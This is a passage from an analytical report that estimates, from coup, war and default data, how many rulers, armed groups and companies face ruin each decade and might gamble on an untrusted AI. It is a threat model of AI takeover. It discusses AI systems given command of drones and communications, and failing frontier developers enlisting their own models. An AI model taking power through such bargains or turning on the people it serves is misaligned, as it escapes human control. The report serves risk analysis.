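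Complete collapses like Somalia's in 1991 are rare, probably no more than a few per decade, and they nearly always accompany a war or a coup. For example, the Center for Systemic Peace dates the start of both Bosnia's failure of central authority and its ethnic war to April 1992. A separate figure for collapsed states would therefore mostly count the same disasters twice.

| What the researchers counted | Period | Total | Average per decade |
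|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts, narrow definition (Powell and Thyne) | 1950–2023 | 492 | 67 |
| Coups and attempts, broad definition (Cline Center) | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 109 |
| The same, with plots | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 143 |
| Ends of regimes of all kinds (Djuve and colleagues) | 1946–2010 | about 750 | about 115 |
| Ends of autocratic regimes (Geddes and colleagues) | 1946–2010 | about 220 | about 34 |
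| Irregular exits of leaders (Archigos) | 1945–2015 | about 145 | about 20 |

The figure of 750 assumes that about 170 of the 925 regimes, roughly one per country, were still in place in 2010.

### Which of these rulers faced ruin?

Adding the rows together would count some events several times. For example, the overthrow of Mali's president by soldiers in March 2012 belongs in all four kinds of data, as a coup, the end of a regime, a leader's irregular exit and the fall of a democracy. Coups can also appear in the data on wars. Powell and Thyne found 38 events in a leading dataset of armed conflicts that they thought were better described as coups.

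Many regimes also end without ruining anybody. Djuve and colleagues record a new regime when a country with competitive elections extends the vote from men to all adults, a change that poses little danger to its leaders. But some reforms that look voluntary are a response to danger. Djuve and colleagues cite research suggesting that the threat of revolution pushed several European governments to liberalise in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Those governments faced ruin, or thought they did, and chose concessions over a desperate gamble.

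The Cline list includes the fates of deposed leaders, which give some idea of how much they had to lose. The older version has 17 successful coups, broadly defined, between 2010 and 2019. Ten of the 17 leaders lost their life or liberty, at least for a time. Gaddafi died, and nine went to jail or house arrest. Another four fled, and the last three suffered none of these fates. All 17 meet the definition of a threatened actor because they lost power, but the last three had much less reason to risk everything on an AI. The same may be true of some who fled, since exile "does not necessarily lead to a disastrous end", as Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa note in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*.

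Rulers who survive a close threat pose the opposite problem, because a list of irregular exits leaves them out. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan kept power through Turkey's coup attempt in July 2016, but for a few hours he could reasonably have expected to lose his office and perhaps his life. About half the coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's list failed. Other rulers stop a plot in secret or frighten the plotters off, and no dataset records these cases.

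The totals above leave out coup plotters, who are threatened actors too. The leaders of a failing coup may face execution, and some plotters might turn to an AI beforehand because they doubt they have enough soldiers. Counting one group of plotters for each failed attempt would raise Powell and Thyne's total by about half.

### Warning time

A ruler cannot enlist an AI if he learns of the danger too late. Warning time runs from when he first has good reason to expect overthrow until he either falls or defeats the threat.

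The coup itself usually leaves almost no time to enlist an AI. In Niger, soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta in the capital for several hours on 29 August 2026 before the government regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). In Benin in December 2025, soldiers announced on television that they had taken power, and the president declared the coup foiled a few hours later, Newsday (2025) reported. A few hours is too short to obtain an AI, connect it to weapons and communications, and give it authority over the people who must carry out its instructions.

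Having little warning of a coup would be less of an obstacle to enlisting an AI that already ran some of the government's systems. A president who used an AI to schedule drone patrols could perhaps give it command of the drones in a few minutes. Otherwise, the relevant rulers are those who fear a coup for months or years before it happens.

Many rulers know well in advance that they might be overthrown. Guinea-Bissau's president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, had survived several coup attempts, the latest only a month before soldiers deposed him in November 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Mali had gone twenty years without an attempt and then had four in about a decade. Powell told VOA that one coup can set off others because it exposes rivalries within the army, and researchers call such a series a "coup trap". General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who took power in a coup in Niger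 in 2023, had reason to worry from his first day in office that he would be overthrown too.

The count should therefore exclude rulers whom a coup takes completely by surprise, since they never get the chance to enlist an AI. It should include a president who spends five years expecting a coup that never comes, because he has plenty of time to enlist one, even though he appears on no list of coups. The purges that followed recent coups in neighbouring countries suggest that such fear is common, but they do not show how many of the leaders who ordered them thought their own fall was likely.

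### A low and a high figure

The low estimate is about 20 rulers per decade. It counts each ruler who faced an open coup attempt, as Powell and Thyne define it, in the latest ten years. There were about 22 attempts in that period, but the number of rulers is lower because Gabon's Ali Bongo faced attempts in both 2019 and 2023, and soldiers took over in Chad in 2021 after the president had died. The estimate includes rulers who had no warning, on the assumption that at least as many others feared a coup that never came.

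The high figure is about 140 per decade. It counts every coup, attempt and plot on the Cline list at the average rate since 1945, and assumes that each threatened a different ruler who had time to respond. It adds nothing for fallen regimes, irregular exits or collapsed states, because the Cline definition already covers most cases in which someone was ruined from within. A decade would reach 140 only if coups became about as common as they were during the Cold War, or if most of the plots that governments announce were real. The list has 47 entries for the 2010s, which suggests that a similar decade would fall much closer to 20.

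## How many governments and armed groups face defeat in war?

Coups are much rarer than they were during the Cold War, but wars have become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the longest-running project that counts armed conflicts, recorded 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most in data going back to 1946. A state-based conflict involves at least one government and kills at least 25 people in battle in a year. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen killed at least 1,000 people, the highest number of such conflicts since 1992.

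Of the 65 conflicts, 52 killed fewer than 1,000 people each, while the war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62% of all battle deaths. Many of the governments in those 52 conflicts were in little danger of falling, though the groups they were fighting may have been in considerable danger.

### From conflicts to sides

The number of conflicts is a poor measure of the number of threatened actors, because the same government can be involved in several. In *Conflict Trends*, a paper for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Rustad (2026) found that the 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, only 16 of which had a single conflict. Myanmar's government was involved in five civil conflicts, and Israel's in two civil conflicts and three with other states.

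Armed groups cause the opposite problem, since one conflict can involve many of them. Uppsala treats all fighting over the same government or territory as a single conflict, and calls each pair of opponents within it a dyad. The average number of dyads per conflict has almost doubled, according to Vision of Humanity's *The Rise of Endless Wars*.

The 57 conflicts that are not wars between states, of which there were eight, each involve at least one armed group. Adding the governments of the 35 countries gives roughly 90 sides in 2025. The real number could be higher, because many conflicts have several rebel groups, or lower, because an organisation like Islamic State fights in several countries and is counted once for each.

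Civil wars also tend to last for years, so adding up the yearly totals for a decade would count a ten-year war ten times. It is better to count each war once, when it ends, and then check whether either side lost everything.

### How wars end

The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz 2021) sorts the endings of armed conflicts into six types. Two are agreements: peace agreements, which settle at least a central part of the dispute, and ceasefires, which only stop the fighting. Two are victories, one for the government and one for the rebels. In the fifth type, one side ceases to exist in its old form. In the sixth, "low activity", there is no agreement or clear winner, but the conflict kills fewer than 25 people in the following year.

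Most civil wars used to end in victory for one side. Howard and Stark (2018), in *How Civil Wars End*, used an earlier version of the same data and found that about 55% of those that ended between 1946 and 1989 did. From 1990 to 2001 only 18% did, while 38% ended in a peace agreement or ceasefire and in the rest the fighting died down without either. From 2002 to 2013 victories rose slightly, to 22%, and agreements or ceasefires fell to 32%.

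Howard and Stark attribute these shifts mainly to outside powers. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted their own side to win outright. Afterward, the United States and its allies pressed for negotiated settlements instead, but after the attacks of September 2001 they became reluctant to negotiate with groups they regarded as terrorists. Between 2002 and 2013, groups on the US State Department's terrorist list took part in 13% of the civil wars that ended by agreement or faded away, but in 41% of those that ended in victory or were ongoing. A listed group has less hope of a negotiated settlement, so losing is more likely to ruin it.

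The newest figures, from the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2025* (2025), show even fewer clear winners. Decisive victories fell from 49% of conflict endings in the 1970s to 9% in the 2010s, and peace agreements fell from 23% to 4%. Over the same period, the share of conflicts that faded into low activity rose from about 20% to nearly 70%.

The 9% is not strictly comparable with Howard and Stark's 22%. Howard and Stark leave out conflicts in which one side dissolved or became a different group, which raises the share of victories. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *2024 Global Peace Index* (2024) includes those conflicts as a separate category.

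Some wars that end without a declared winner are defeats for one side. Kreutz warns that a conflict may fade because one side's military operations succeeded, or because the rebels changed strategy, started exploring talks or began fighting each other, and the data do not distinguish these cases. The Algerian rebel group GIA, for example, is recorded as a case of low activity in 2003. It carried out occasional attacks for another two years, and by 2010 its remaining members had joined another organisation. Guatemala's civil war always appears in the literature as a negotiated settlement, although the army had almost completely crushed the guerrillas before they signed.

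The count of endings can also be too high. Uppsala records an ending after one quiet year, so a war that stops and starts can be counted as ending several times.

### A steadier number of defeats

The share of wars ending in victory has fallen, but the number of losing sides may not have. *Ending Civil Wars* (Toft, 2010) covers only large civil wars, those averaging at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Of the 113 that ended between 1940 and 2000, 79 ended in victory. Victories made up at least 75% of endings in every decade until the 1980s, but only 41% in the 1990s. However, 37 of these wars ended in the 1990s, far more than in any earlier decade, so about 15 ended in victory, slightly more than the average of 13 per decade over the previous five decades.

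Other datasets give similar totals. Howard and Stark list 62 civil wars that ended by agreement or faded away between 2002 and 2013. If those were 78% of all endings, about 80 wars ended and 17 or 18 of them ended in victory, or roughly 15 per decade. *Civil war termination* (Fearon and Laitin, 2008) classified 118 wars that had ended since 1955 and found a decisive military result in 79, also about 15 per decade. *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes* has the lowest total. Its data cover conflicts from the end of the Cold War to 2010. Of the 77 that had ended, rebels won ten and governments won four.

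| Dataset | Period | Wars that ended | Outright victories | Victories per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toft, large civil wars | 1940–2000 | 113 | 79 | about 13 |
| Fearon and Laitin | 1955–mid-2000s | 118 | 79 | about 15 |
| *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes* | about 1990–2010 | 77 | 14 | about 7 |
| Howard and Stark | 2002–2013 | about 80 | 17 or 18 | about 15 |

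Three of the four rows agree partly by luck, since the researchers chose different wars and used different criteria to separate a victory from a lopsided settlement. Still, it is hard to get a number much below 5 or much above 15 from any of the rows.

### Fights for the capital and fights for a province

How much a side loses in defeat depends on what the war is about. Fearon and Laitin therefore separate rebels who want to take over the central government from those who want independence or autonomy for a region.

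In 70 completed fights for control of the central government, the government won decisively 31 times and the rebels 17 times. Another nine ended with the government dominant but willing to make some concessions, and four ended when foreign forces intervened. Only nine led to power-sharing, and in at least three of those one side later took full control.

Fearon and Laitin offer a model of why so few of these wars end in compromise. If the two sides share power, one of them may later seize all of it. The winner will then be tempted to kill or imprison its rivals, because otherwise they could go back to war. When the winner would gain by doing this, both sides can prefer power-sharing to fighting only if

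2c ≥ pd + k(1 − pδ).

Here c is what each side loses in a year of fighting, p is the chance that the year produces no winner, d is what an eliminated side loses each year, k is what the winner loses by eliminating the other side, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight each side gives to next year compared with this one.

Suppose each side loses 10 points in a year of war, a stalemate is 90% likely, and the winner loses almost nothing by eliminating the loser. The two sides can then agree to share power only if elimination is no worse than losing about 22 points a year, because 20 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 22. If the losers expect worse, both sides fight on, even if neither hates the other. Fearon and Laitin describe the willingness to kill as "a matter of prudence rather than passion".

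Leaders in such a war fully qualify as threatened actors, because defeat may cost them their lives and they cannot rely on an enemy's promise to spare them.

Separatist wars often end less decisively. Of the 48 that had ended, governments crushed the rebels in 23. Rebels gained minor concessions in six, substantial autonomy in 11 and de facto control of their region in eight. A government that loses a province usually still governs the rest of the country, so those eight defeats should not count as ruin.

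Separatists can also lose without being destroyed. Nigeria defeated breakaway Biafra in 1970, but the Biafran leader who signed the surrender got his former rank back within days, with full retirement benefits. In India, Assam's separatists held talks with the government on and off from 2005, and their conflict faded out in 2010 without their winning any political concessions. Senegal's 2004 agreement with the Casamance rebels offered an amnesty, help returning to civilian life and a promise of political dialogue, but no autonomy for the region.

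Even so, some separatists are completely defeated. The Armenian separatists of Nagorno-Karabakh won their war against Azerbaijan in 1994 and ran the territory for almost three decades. In September 2023 Azerbaijan retook it in about a day, and the separatist government agreed to dissolve itself.

Of Fearon and Laitin's 79 decisive results, 48 were in fights for control of the central government. In another 23 a separatist movement was crushed, and in eight a government lost a region. Defeats of the first two kinds, roughly nine in ten of the total, could ruin the loser, although the example of Biafra suggests that the true share is a little lower.

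### Wars between states

Governments seldom lose outright to other governments. An appendix to *How and When Armed Conflicts End* (Kreutz 2010), the article that introduced the Uppsala data, compares 54 endings of conflicts between states from 1946 to 2001 with the codings in another dataset. Eleven ended in victory, nine in a peace agreement, 18 in a ceasefire, and 16 in none of these ways. The other dataset recorded an imposed settlement in nine of the 11 victories, so the two sources largely agree on who lost. Eleven victories over this period means that about two governments lost per decade, and some of them stayed in office.

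The recent rise in such conflicts could increase this number, but probably by less than the headline figures suggest. PRIO's list for 2025 includes clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, India and Pakistan, and Afghanistan and Pakistan. Clashes like these can kill many people without bringing either government close to collapse. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the confrontations involving Israel, Iran and the United States are more dangerous for the governments involved. Rustad notes that the United States and Iran were at war in 2026.

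States now almost never disappear through conquest. Uppsala's data include Hyderabad, a princely state that India absorbed in 1948. South Vietnam ceased to exist after North Vietnam defeated it in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition restored it within months. At that rate, conquest eliminates perhaps one state every few decades, and its government is already counted among the losers.

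The Uppsala category for sides that cease to exist cannot be used as a list of states that disappeared. It includes Somalia in 1996 and 2002, when the researchers could not identify a central government, and the Soviet Union's conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, which ended when the territory was no longer Soviet. It also includes rebel groups that merely merged with others or changed their territorial aims.

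### How long losing sides have to act

A side that loses a war usually has months to respond, while the target of a coup may have only hours. In the Uppsala data up to 2012, civil conflicts that ended in victory had typically lasted about six months, while those that ended in a peace agreement had lasted almost five years on average. Only nine victories came after five or more years of fighting. Six months is long enough to download and test an open-weight model, and perhaps to connect it to weapons and communications.

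The six-month figure covers very different events. Uppsala starts a new episode when fighting resumes after a quiet year, so a victory can look quick even if the two sides have been enemies for decades. Other episodes really were quick, such as Romania's revolution of December 1989, which appears in the data as a rebel victory on the 23rd, followed by the defeat of Nicolae Ceaușescu's remaining forces on the 25th. Coup attempts that led to fighting also lower the typical length. Fearon and Laitin give a median of about seven years for civil wars since 1945, and less than three months for wars between states.

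Even a side that has held out for ten years may have only a few weeks' warning of defeat. Fearon and Laitin studied 30 randomly selected civil wars and found that the arrival or departure of foreign support commonly ended them. Syria's government had controlled most of the country's large cities for years before a rebel offensive took Damascus in less than two weeks, in December 2024.

Sudden reversals of this kind may become more common. The number of civil conflicts in which foreign troops fight has risen by 175% since 2010, the Institute for Economics & Peace reports, so more governments and rebels now depend on a backer who could leave. But a government that knows it would fall within weeks of its backer leaving has reason to look for another protector well before that happens.

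### Defeats per decade

About 80 civil wars ended from 2002 to 2013, or about 66 per decade. If only 9% end in outright victory, as in the 2010s, six sides lose per decade. Excluding one government that loses only a region leaves five. About two-thirds of these would have been fighting for the capital and the rest for a province. Adding two governments that lose wars between states gives a cautious estimate of seven losing sides per decade.

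That is probably too low, because it leaves out every side that feared defeat and escaped it, and every defeat recorded as a conflict fading away. A generous estimate includes both and allows for growth in the number of wars. Howard and Stark's figures imply that about 29 civil wars were still going on at the end of 2013, while Uppsala counted 57 in 2025, so the number that end per decade might double to about 130.

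| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Civil conflicts that end in a decade | 66 | 130 |
| Sides that lose outright (9% of endings) | 6 | 12 |
| Defeats hidden among conflicts that fade away | 0 | 30 |
| Less governments that lose only a region | −1 | −1 |
| Sides that expect defeat but recover | 0 | 41 |
| Losing governments in wars between states | 2 | 8 |
| **Threatened actors per decade** | **7** | **90** |

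Two entries in the high column are little more than guesses. The 30 hidden defeats come from assuming that about 70% of the 130 conflicts fade away, and that one in three of those leaves one side defeated. The 41 recoveries come from assuming that for every side that loses a civil war, another comes close to defeat and recovers. Ukraine's government is the best-known recent example of such a recovery, though in a war between states. Many observers expected it to fall within days of the invasion in February 2022. The last row has eight losing governments, four times the historical rate, because the number of conflicts between states quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

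Both columns leave out groups that fight only each other, such as rival drug cartels. Uppsala recorded 75 of these non-state conflicts in 2025, including 14 in Nigeria. A cartel that expects its rivals to wipe it out is also a threatened actor, and some cartels have more money than most rebels. Uppsala's figures on how conflicts end do not cover these groups, so any estimate of how many face defeat would be a guess.

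The data on coups and wars overlap, so the high figures of 140 for coups and 90 for wars include some of the same people.

The total of 7 is the better supported of the two, but it counts sides that lost, and the estimate requires the number that expected to lose. Most of the datasets record 15 outright victories per decade. If one other side narrowly escaped defeat for each of those victories, about 30 sides per decade would have expected to lose.

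## How many companies face failure, and which of them matter here?

Companies fail far more often than governments fall or armies lose. In the United States alone, about 1.23 million workplaces closed for good in the year to March 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). At that rate, about 12 million close per decade. But only about eleven companies in the world train AI models at or near the frontier of capability. Companies can therefore dominate the count of threatened actors or barely change it, depending on which failures are included.

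### Closures, bankruptcies and defaults

Most closures involve very few people. Some are branches of companies that survive, such as one restaurant in a chain. When whole firms closed in the last quarter of 2025, they shed 911,000 jobs, of which 874,000 were at firms with fewer than 50 employees. At most 160 of the firms that closed in that quarter can have had 250 employees or more. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides each firm's losses among the size classes it passes through as it shrinks. Every closing firm of that size therefore adds 200 jobs to the losses in the class for 50 to 249 employees, and closures cost that class 32,000 jobs in all.)

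Bankruptcy filings leave out most small firms. S&P Global (2025) counted 717 filings by larger US companies from January to November 2025, already the highest yearly total since 2010. The threshold for "larger" is low, since a private company needs only $10 million in assets or debts to be counted.

Companies that have credit ratings and default are an even narrower group. A company defaults when it misses a debt payment, or when it is in distress and gets its lenders to accept much less than it promised them. S&P Global (2025) recorded 145 defaults worldwide in 2024 among the companies it rates, and 1,251 from 2015 to 2024. The yearly number varies widely with the economy, from 24 in 2007 to 268 in 2009. S&P Global has since reported a 19% fall in 2025, to about 117. The count for 2026 had reached 45 by 18 June, compared with 234 at the same point in 2009, according to *Attempting to quantify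 the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026).

As with coups and wars, a list of failures leaves out those who expected to fail but recovered. About three-quarters of the rated companies that defaulted in 2024 had begun the year in the agency's lowest rating category, and 28% of the companies in that category defaulted. This implies that about 340 companies began the year in serious danger and about 245 of them did not default.

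### Why bankruptcy rarely makes people desperate

A default is usually much milder than a military defeat. In 2024, 59% of defaults were distressed exchanges, in which lenders swap their claims for new ones worth less and the company keeps operating. S&P Global notes that private owners often use these deals to reduce a company's debt while keeping control of it. Ford was the largest defaulter of 2009, with $71 billion of debt, but it never went bankrupt.

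Bankruptcy seldom ruins the people who run a company. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. In the United States, a bankrupt company can also delay paying its creditors while it reorganises, often under the same managers. If it closes anyway, the managers can look for other jobs.

These protections weaken the motive to gamble. The ruler in the earlier example, who had a one-in-ten chance of rescue, could accept a disaster up to about 11 points worse than surrender. A chief executive might have the same odds and value her company's survival at 100 points, but value life after bankruptcy at 60 instead of 0 because she expects to find another good job. Rescue is worth only 40 points more to her than failure, so the gamble makes sense only if disaster is no more than about 4.4 points worse than bankruptcy (0.1 ×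 40 ÷ 0.9). A criminal conviction would be far worse than that, as would an AI that turned on her.

But limited liability also gives shareholders a reason to gamble, because the creditors bear most of the loss. Consider a company with debts of 100 and assets of 80. If it closes now, the creditors get 80 and the shareholders get nothing. Suppose it could bet everything on a project that has a 10% chance of raising its assets to 200 and otherwise reduces them to 20. The shareholders' expected payoff rises from 0 to 10, while the creditors' falls from 80 to 28. So the shareholders should want the project even though it destroys more than half of the company's value on average.

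Limited liability makes a failing company's managers readier than a dictator to enlist an untrusted AI if they fear only that it will lose the last of the money. It gives no protection to managers who think the AI might commit serious crimes in their name or harm them personally. Many managers may well fear only the financial loss, and some of them will surely let AI agents trade or negotiate for them with too little supervision. But most of them have little more than a bank account and some rented computers to hand over, and they could cancel both.

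### Companies with more to lose

Bankruptcy is much worse for an executive who has been hiding a fraud. The largest rated companies to default in 2001, 2002 and 2003 were Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat, and senior executives of all three went to prison. They are three of the 27 companies that were the largest defaulter in some year from 1994 to 2024. The share of ordinary defaulters whose senior executives go to prison must be much lower, because large frauds can cause very large defaults and attract prosecutors' attention.

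Credit ratings also miss many frauds. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, within about ten days of a damaging news report, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year sentence. Ten days is a short time to arrange any rescue, but a fraudster usually knows about the missing money long before anyone else.

Companies with close links to a state may be armed, or the government may depend on them. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, faced absorption by the defence ministry. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent his troops towards Moscow in response, then called them off, and died in a plane crash two months later. Few companies resemble Wagner, and Venezuela's state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela, is a more typical case. It was the largest rated defaulter in both 2016 and 2017. Its collapse would almost certainly have endangered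 the government, which depended on its oil revenue, and a ruler in that position is already counted among the threatened rulers.

Criminal enterprises have no limited liability or bankruptcy courts, and if they fail, their leaders may be imprisoned or murdered. Ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' computers and demand payment, have fewer weapons than drug cartels but are used to running software on other people's machines. Police forces broke into the systems of three leading gangs, Hive, ALPHV and LockBit, between January 2023 and February 2024, but LockBit was back online within a week.

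### AI developers

Unlike every other threatened actor, AI developers already have a powerful AI, and they may well not trust it. In the earlier illustration, only one threatened actor in ten could obtain a strong enough AI. A failing frontier developer equally willing to take the risk would therefore add as much to the expected number of bargains as ten other threatened actors.

*AI Chip Users* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the five developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* adds "China's six leading AI firms" in a study dated October 2026, presumably the six whose job postings Epoch AI examined separately: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. That makes eleven developers at or near the frontier in autumn 2026.

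Other definitions give somewhat different numbers. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) covered seven companies in September 2025, chosen because they were near the frontier or of most commercial importance. Epoch AI lists twelve developers that had, by about mid-2025, trained a model with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly half as many as GPT-4 needed. The list includes several companies outside the eleven, such as France's Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, best known for delivering food, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Adding these companies to the eleven, along with Microsoft, Tencent and the Chinese start-up StepFun, brings the number to about twenty.

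At least five developers left the race in 2024 and 2025:

- Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection in March 2024.
- Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept, a smaller developer, that June.
- Google hired the founders of Character.AI in August 2024, and the company stopped building its own large models.
- 01.AI gave up training very large models in early 2025.
- Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine.

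The last two were among the six Chinese start-ups that Osawa calls the "six little dragons" in *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*. A developer can still compete after a merger. Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in early 2026 and is still on the list of eleven, as SpaceXAI.

None of the five went bankrupt, and several of their leaders moved to senior jobs at richer companies. They lost far less than a defeated army does, so they had little reason to risk everything on their own AI. Several of the eleven also belong to much larger companies. If Google closed its AI laboratory, Google itself would survive and most of the researchers would have job offers within days.

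However, an AI developer can come close to ruin and still keep competing. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The company's survival was in doubt for five days, until Altman returned. Lists of defaults and closures don't include this episode.

The past few years may also be a poor guide because spending has grown so much. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The six Chinese firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company that spends as much as Anthropic could run out of money quickly if its investors lost confidence, and fewer buyers could afford to rescue it.

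### A strict count and a loose one

A strict rule would count only developers at or near the frontier that leave the race. Twelve developers have appeared on the list of very large models. Most joined in 2024, and by late 2026 their time on the list added up to about 30 years. Inflection is the only clear departure, so each developer's chance of leaving is about one in 30 per year. If newcomers replace those that leave, eleven developers would have about four departures per decade (11 × 10 ÷ 30). This estimate rests on a single case, so the true number could easily be one or ten.

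A loose rule covers the wider group of twenty developers and assumes they drop out at the faster rate of the little dragons. Two of the six little dragons dropped out in roughly 20 company-years, or about 10% a year. At that rate, the twenty developers would have 20 departures per decade. The rule also includes armed or state-linked firms, criminal enterprises, and companies whose leaders expect prison.

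| Companies facing ruin, per decade | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 4 | 20 |
| Companies whose leaders expect prison | 0 | 50 |
| Armed or state-linked companies not already counted | 0 | 5 |
| Criminal enterprises | 0 | 25 |
| **Total** | **4** | **100** |

Most of the loose total is guesswork. The 50 comes from assuming that 2% of the decade's roughly 1,250 rated defaulters have leaders who expect prison, and that the same is true of an equal number of unrated companies. The 25 comes from counting two or three large criminal groups a year, about the recent pace of police operations against ransomware gangs. Some of the cartels among them may also be fighting governments, in which case the war data already include them.

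Even the loose count should exclude ordinary failing firms, such as florists and sandwich shops, because almost none of them could give an AI anything it needed. Including them would also make the whole answer depend on an arbitrary guess about the chance of a bargain per closure. If each of the 12 million American closures in a decade carried the 0.5% chance used earlier as an illustration, we would expect 60,000 bargains, which is absurd. A much smaller chance doesn't solve the problem. At one in ten million per closure, the chance of at least one bargain in the decade would be 70%, and at one in a billion it would be about 1%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two rates.

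## How often do threatened actors gamble on a partner they cannot control?

A ruler facing ruin can negotiate, flee, fight on with what he has, or take a drastic gamble. Political scientists have mostly studied such gambles in war, asking which leaders start wars when they are in trouble and which keep fighting when they are losing. Inviting in a foreign army is a closer parallel to enlisting an AI, because the ruler gives power to a partner that could turn on him.

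### Starting a war to prevent a coup

A leader's danger depends heavily on how he loses office. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) found that about 8% of leaders who left office under their country's normal rules later suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those whom rivals forced out, usually in a coup.

In 2003 Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis, the opposite of what one would expect if threatened leaders gambled. But that result combined leaders who feared the voters with leaders who feared their own soldiers. They separated the two groups in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), which covers more than eighty years of conflicts, and concluded that leaders who expect to be removed by force have much to gain from a fight and little to lose. A president who expects to lose an election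 would be risking a peaceful retirement.

Uganda's dictator Idi Amin is one of Goemans's examples. In 1978 the economy was failing and Amin was purging his inner circle. After his vice-president had a suspicious car accident, the vice-president's supporters in the army revolted, and the survivors fled to Tanzania. Amin sent soldiers after them, which started a war. Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no battle, and concluded that Amin's side had executed them as mutineers and dumped them to look like casualties. The gamble failed when Tanzania's army took Kampala in April 1979, even though Libya had sent troops to help Amin. He spent the rest of his life in exile.

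Few rulers threatened by a coup start a war. The Correlates of War project, a standard list of wars, has fewer than 40 wars between states from 1945 to 2007, while Powell and Thyne list more than 450 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010. Even if a ruler afraid of a coup had started every one of those wars, there would have been less than one war for every ten coup attempts. This ratio is only a rough guide to the share of rulers who gamble, because some survive several attempts, some have no convenient enemy, and some start crises that stop short of war. Still, it is evidence against the idea that most rulers in danger of a coup choose the most drastic remedy they can find.

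A ruler who fears his own officers can use a war to send the dangerous ones to the front, as Goemans points out. An AI might also reduce the danger, because if it flew the drones and ran the communications, he would need those officers less. He may prefer to rely on an AI with no allies in the army, even if he has no good grounds to trust it either.

### Fighting on in a losing war

A government that is losing a war can settle, or it can keep fighting and hope its luck turns. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) argues that the choice depends on the type of regime. When democracies learn they will probably lose, they lower their war aims and try to settle. So do highly repressive dictatorships that exclude most people from power. Mixed regimes, which repress and exclude people only moderately, refuse to lower their aims and sometimes raise them.

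The reason is what happens to the leader afterwards. Suppose that staying in power is worth 100 points to a leader, losing office but retiring in peace is worth 40, and losing it with exile, prison or death is worth 0. Fighting on has a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of a disastrous defeat that leaves him with 0, so it is worth 20 points on average. A dictator who can use repression to stay in power after a moderate defeat keeps most of his 100 points by settling. A democratic leader who settles loses the next election and gets 40. But the leader of a mixed regime can expect severe punishment even for a moderate defeat, so settling is worth 0 to him and he fights on.

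As this predicts, Goemans (2000) found in *Fighting for Survival* that wars in which a mixed regime is losing last longer than other wars and kill more soldiers on both sides.

Germany in the First World War is the best-known example, though a messy one. 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (2017) describes how nationalist groups demanded more territory as the war got worse. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, had privately scaled back his own aims but kept promising annexations, because he thought the public would not accept a peace without reward after so many deaths. In February 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships without restriction to try to end the war, but this brought in the United States and made defeat inevitable.

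That fits the theory well, but other parts of the story don't. German war aims reached their height in 1918, after Russia's collapse had made victory look possible again, so hope strongly influenced them. In the autumn of 1917, Germany's civilian leaders were also willing to consider a peace in the west that restored the old borders. Britain, which was not a mixed regime in Goemans's sense, also developed a very long list of secondary war aims, partly because its leaders had become pessimistic about how the war would end (Millman 2017, *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Great Britain and Ireland)*).

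Russia's new Bolshevik government gave in to Germany in 1918. On 10 February it tried to end the war by refusing to fight. The Germans resumed their advance, and when the Bolsheviks accepted the original terms, Germany replied with harsher ones, which the Bolsheviks accepted a day later. They gave up a large part of Russia but kept control of the rest, which was better for them than a last stand. Their experience may have discouraged others from doing the same, though, since a losing side that offers to settle cannot count on getting the terms it was first offered.

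Similar incentives appear in civil wars. *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (Prorok 2015) compared leaders who were responsible for a war with those who were not. Responsible leaders had held power when the war began, or had political or family ties to the leader who did. They were 65% to 96% more likely to be punished if the war went badly, 69% less likely to make concessions to end it, and 315% more likely to finish with either a major victory or total defeat.

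Timing could account for some of the difference in outcomes. Quick victories and defeats nearly always happen under the original leaders, because a war has to last a while before a successor takes over. But the finding on concessions fits the other evidence. Colombia's peace talks with the FARC rebels began in 2012, soon after both sides had come under leaders who were not responsible for starting the war. *Led Astray*, a later article (Prorok 2018), makes the same argument about how long civil wars last, and finds the incentive to gamble strongest among rebel leaders and those heads of government who are at high risk of punishment.

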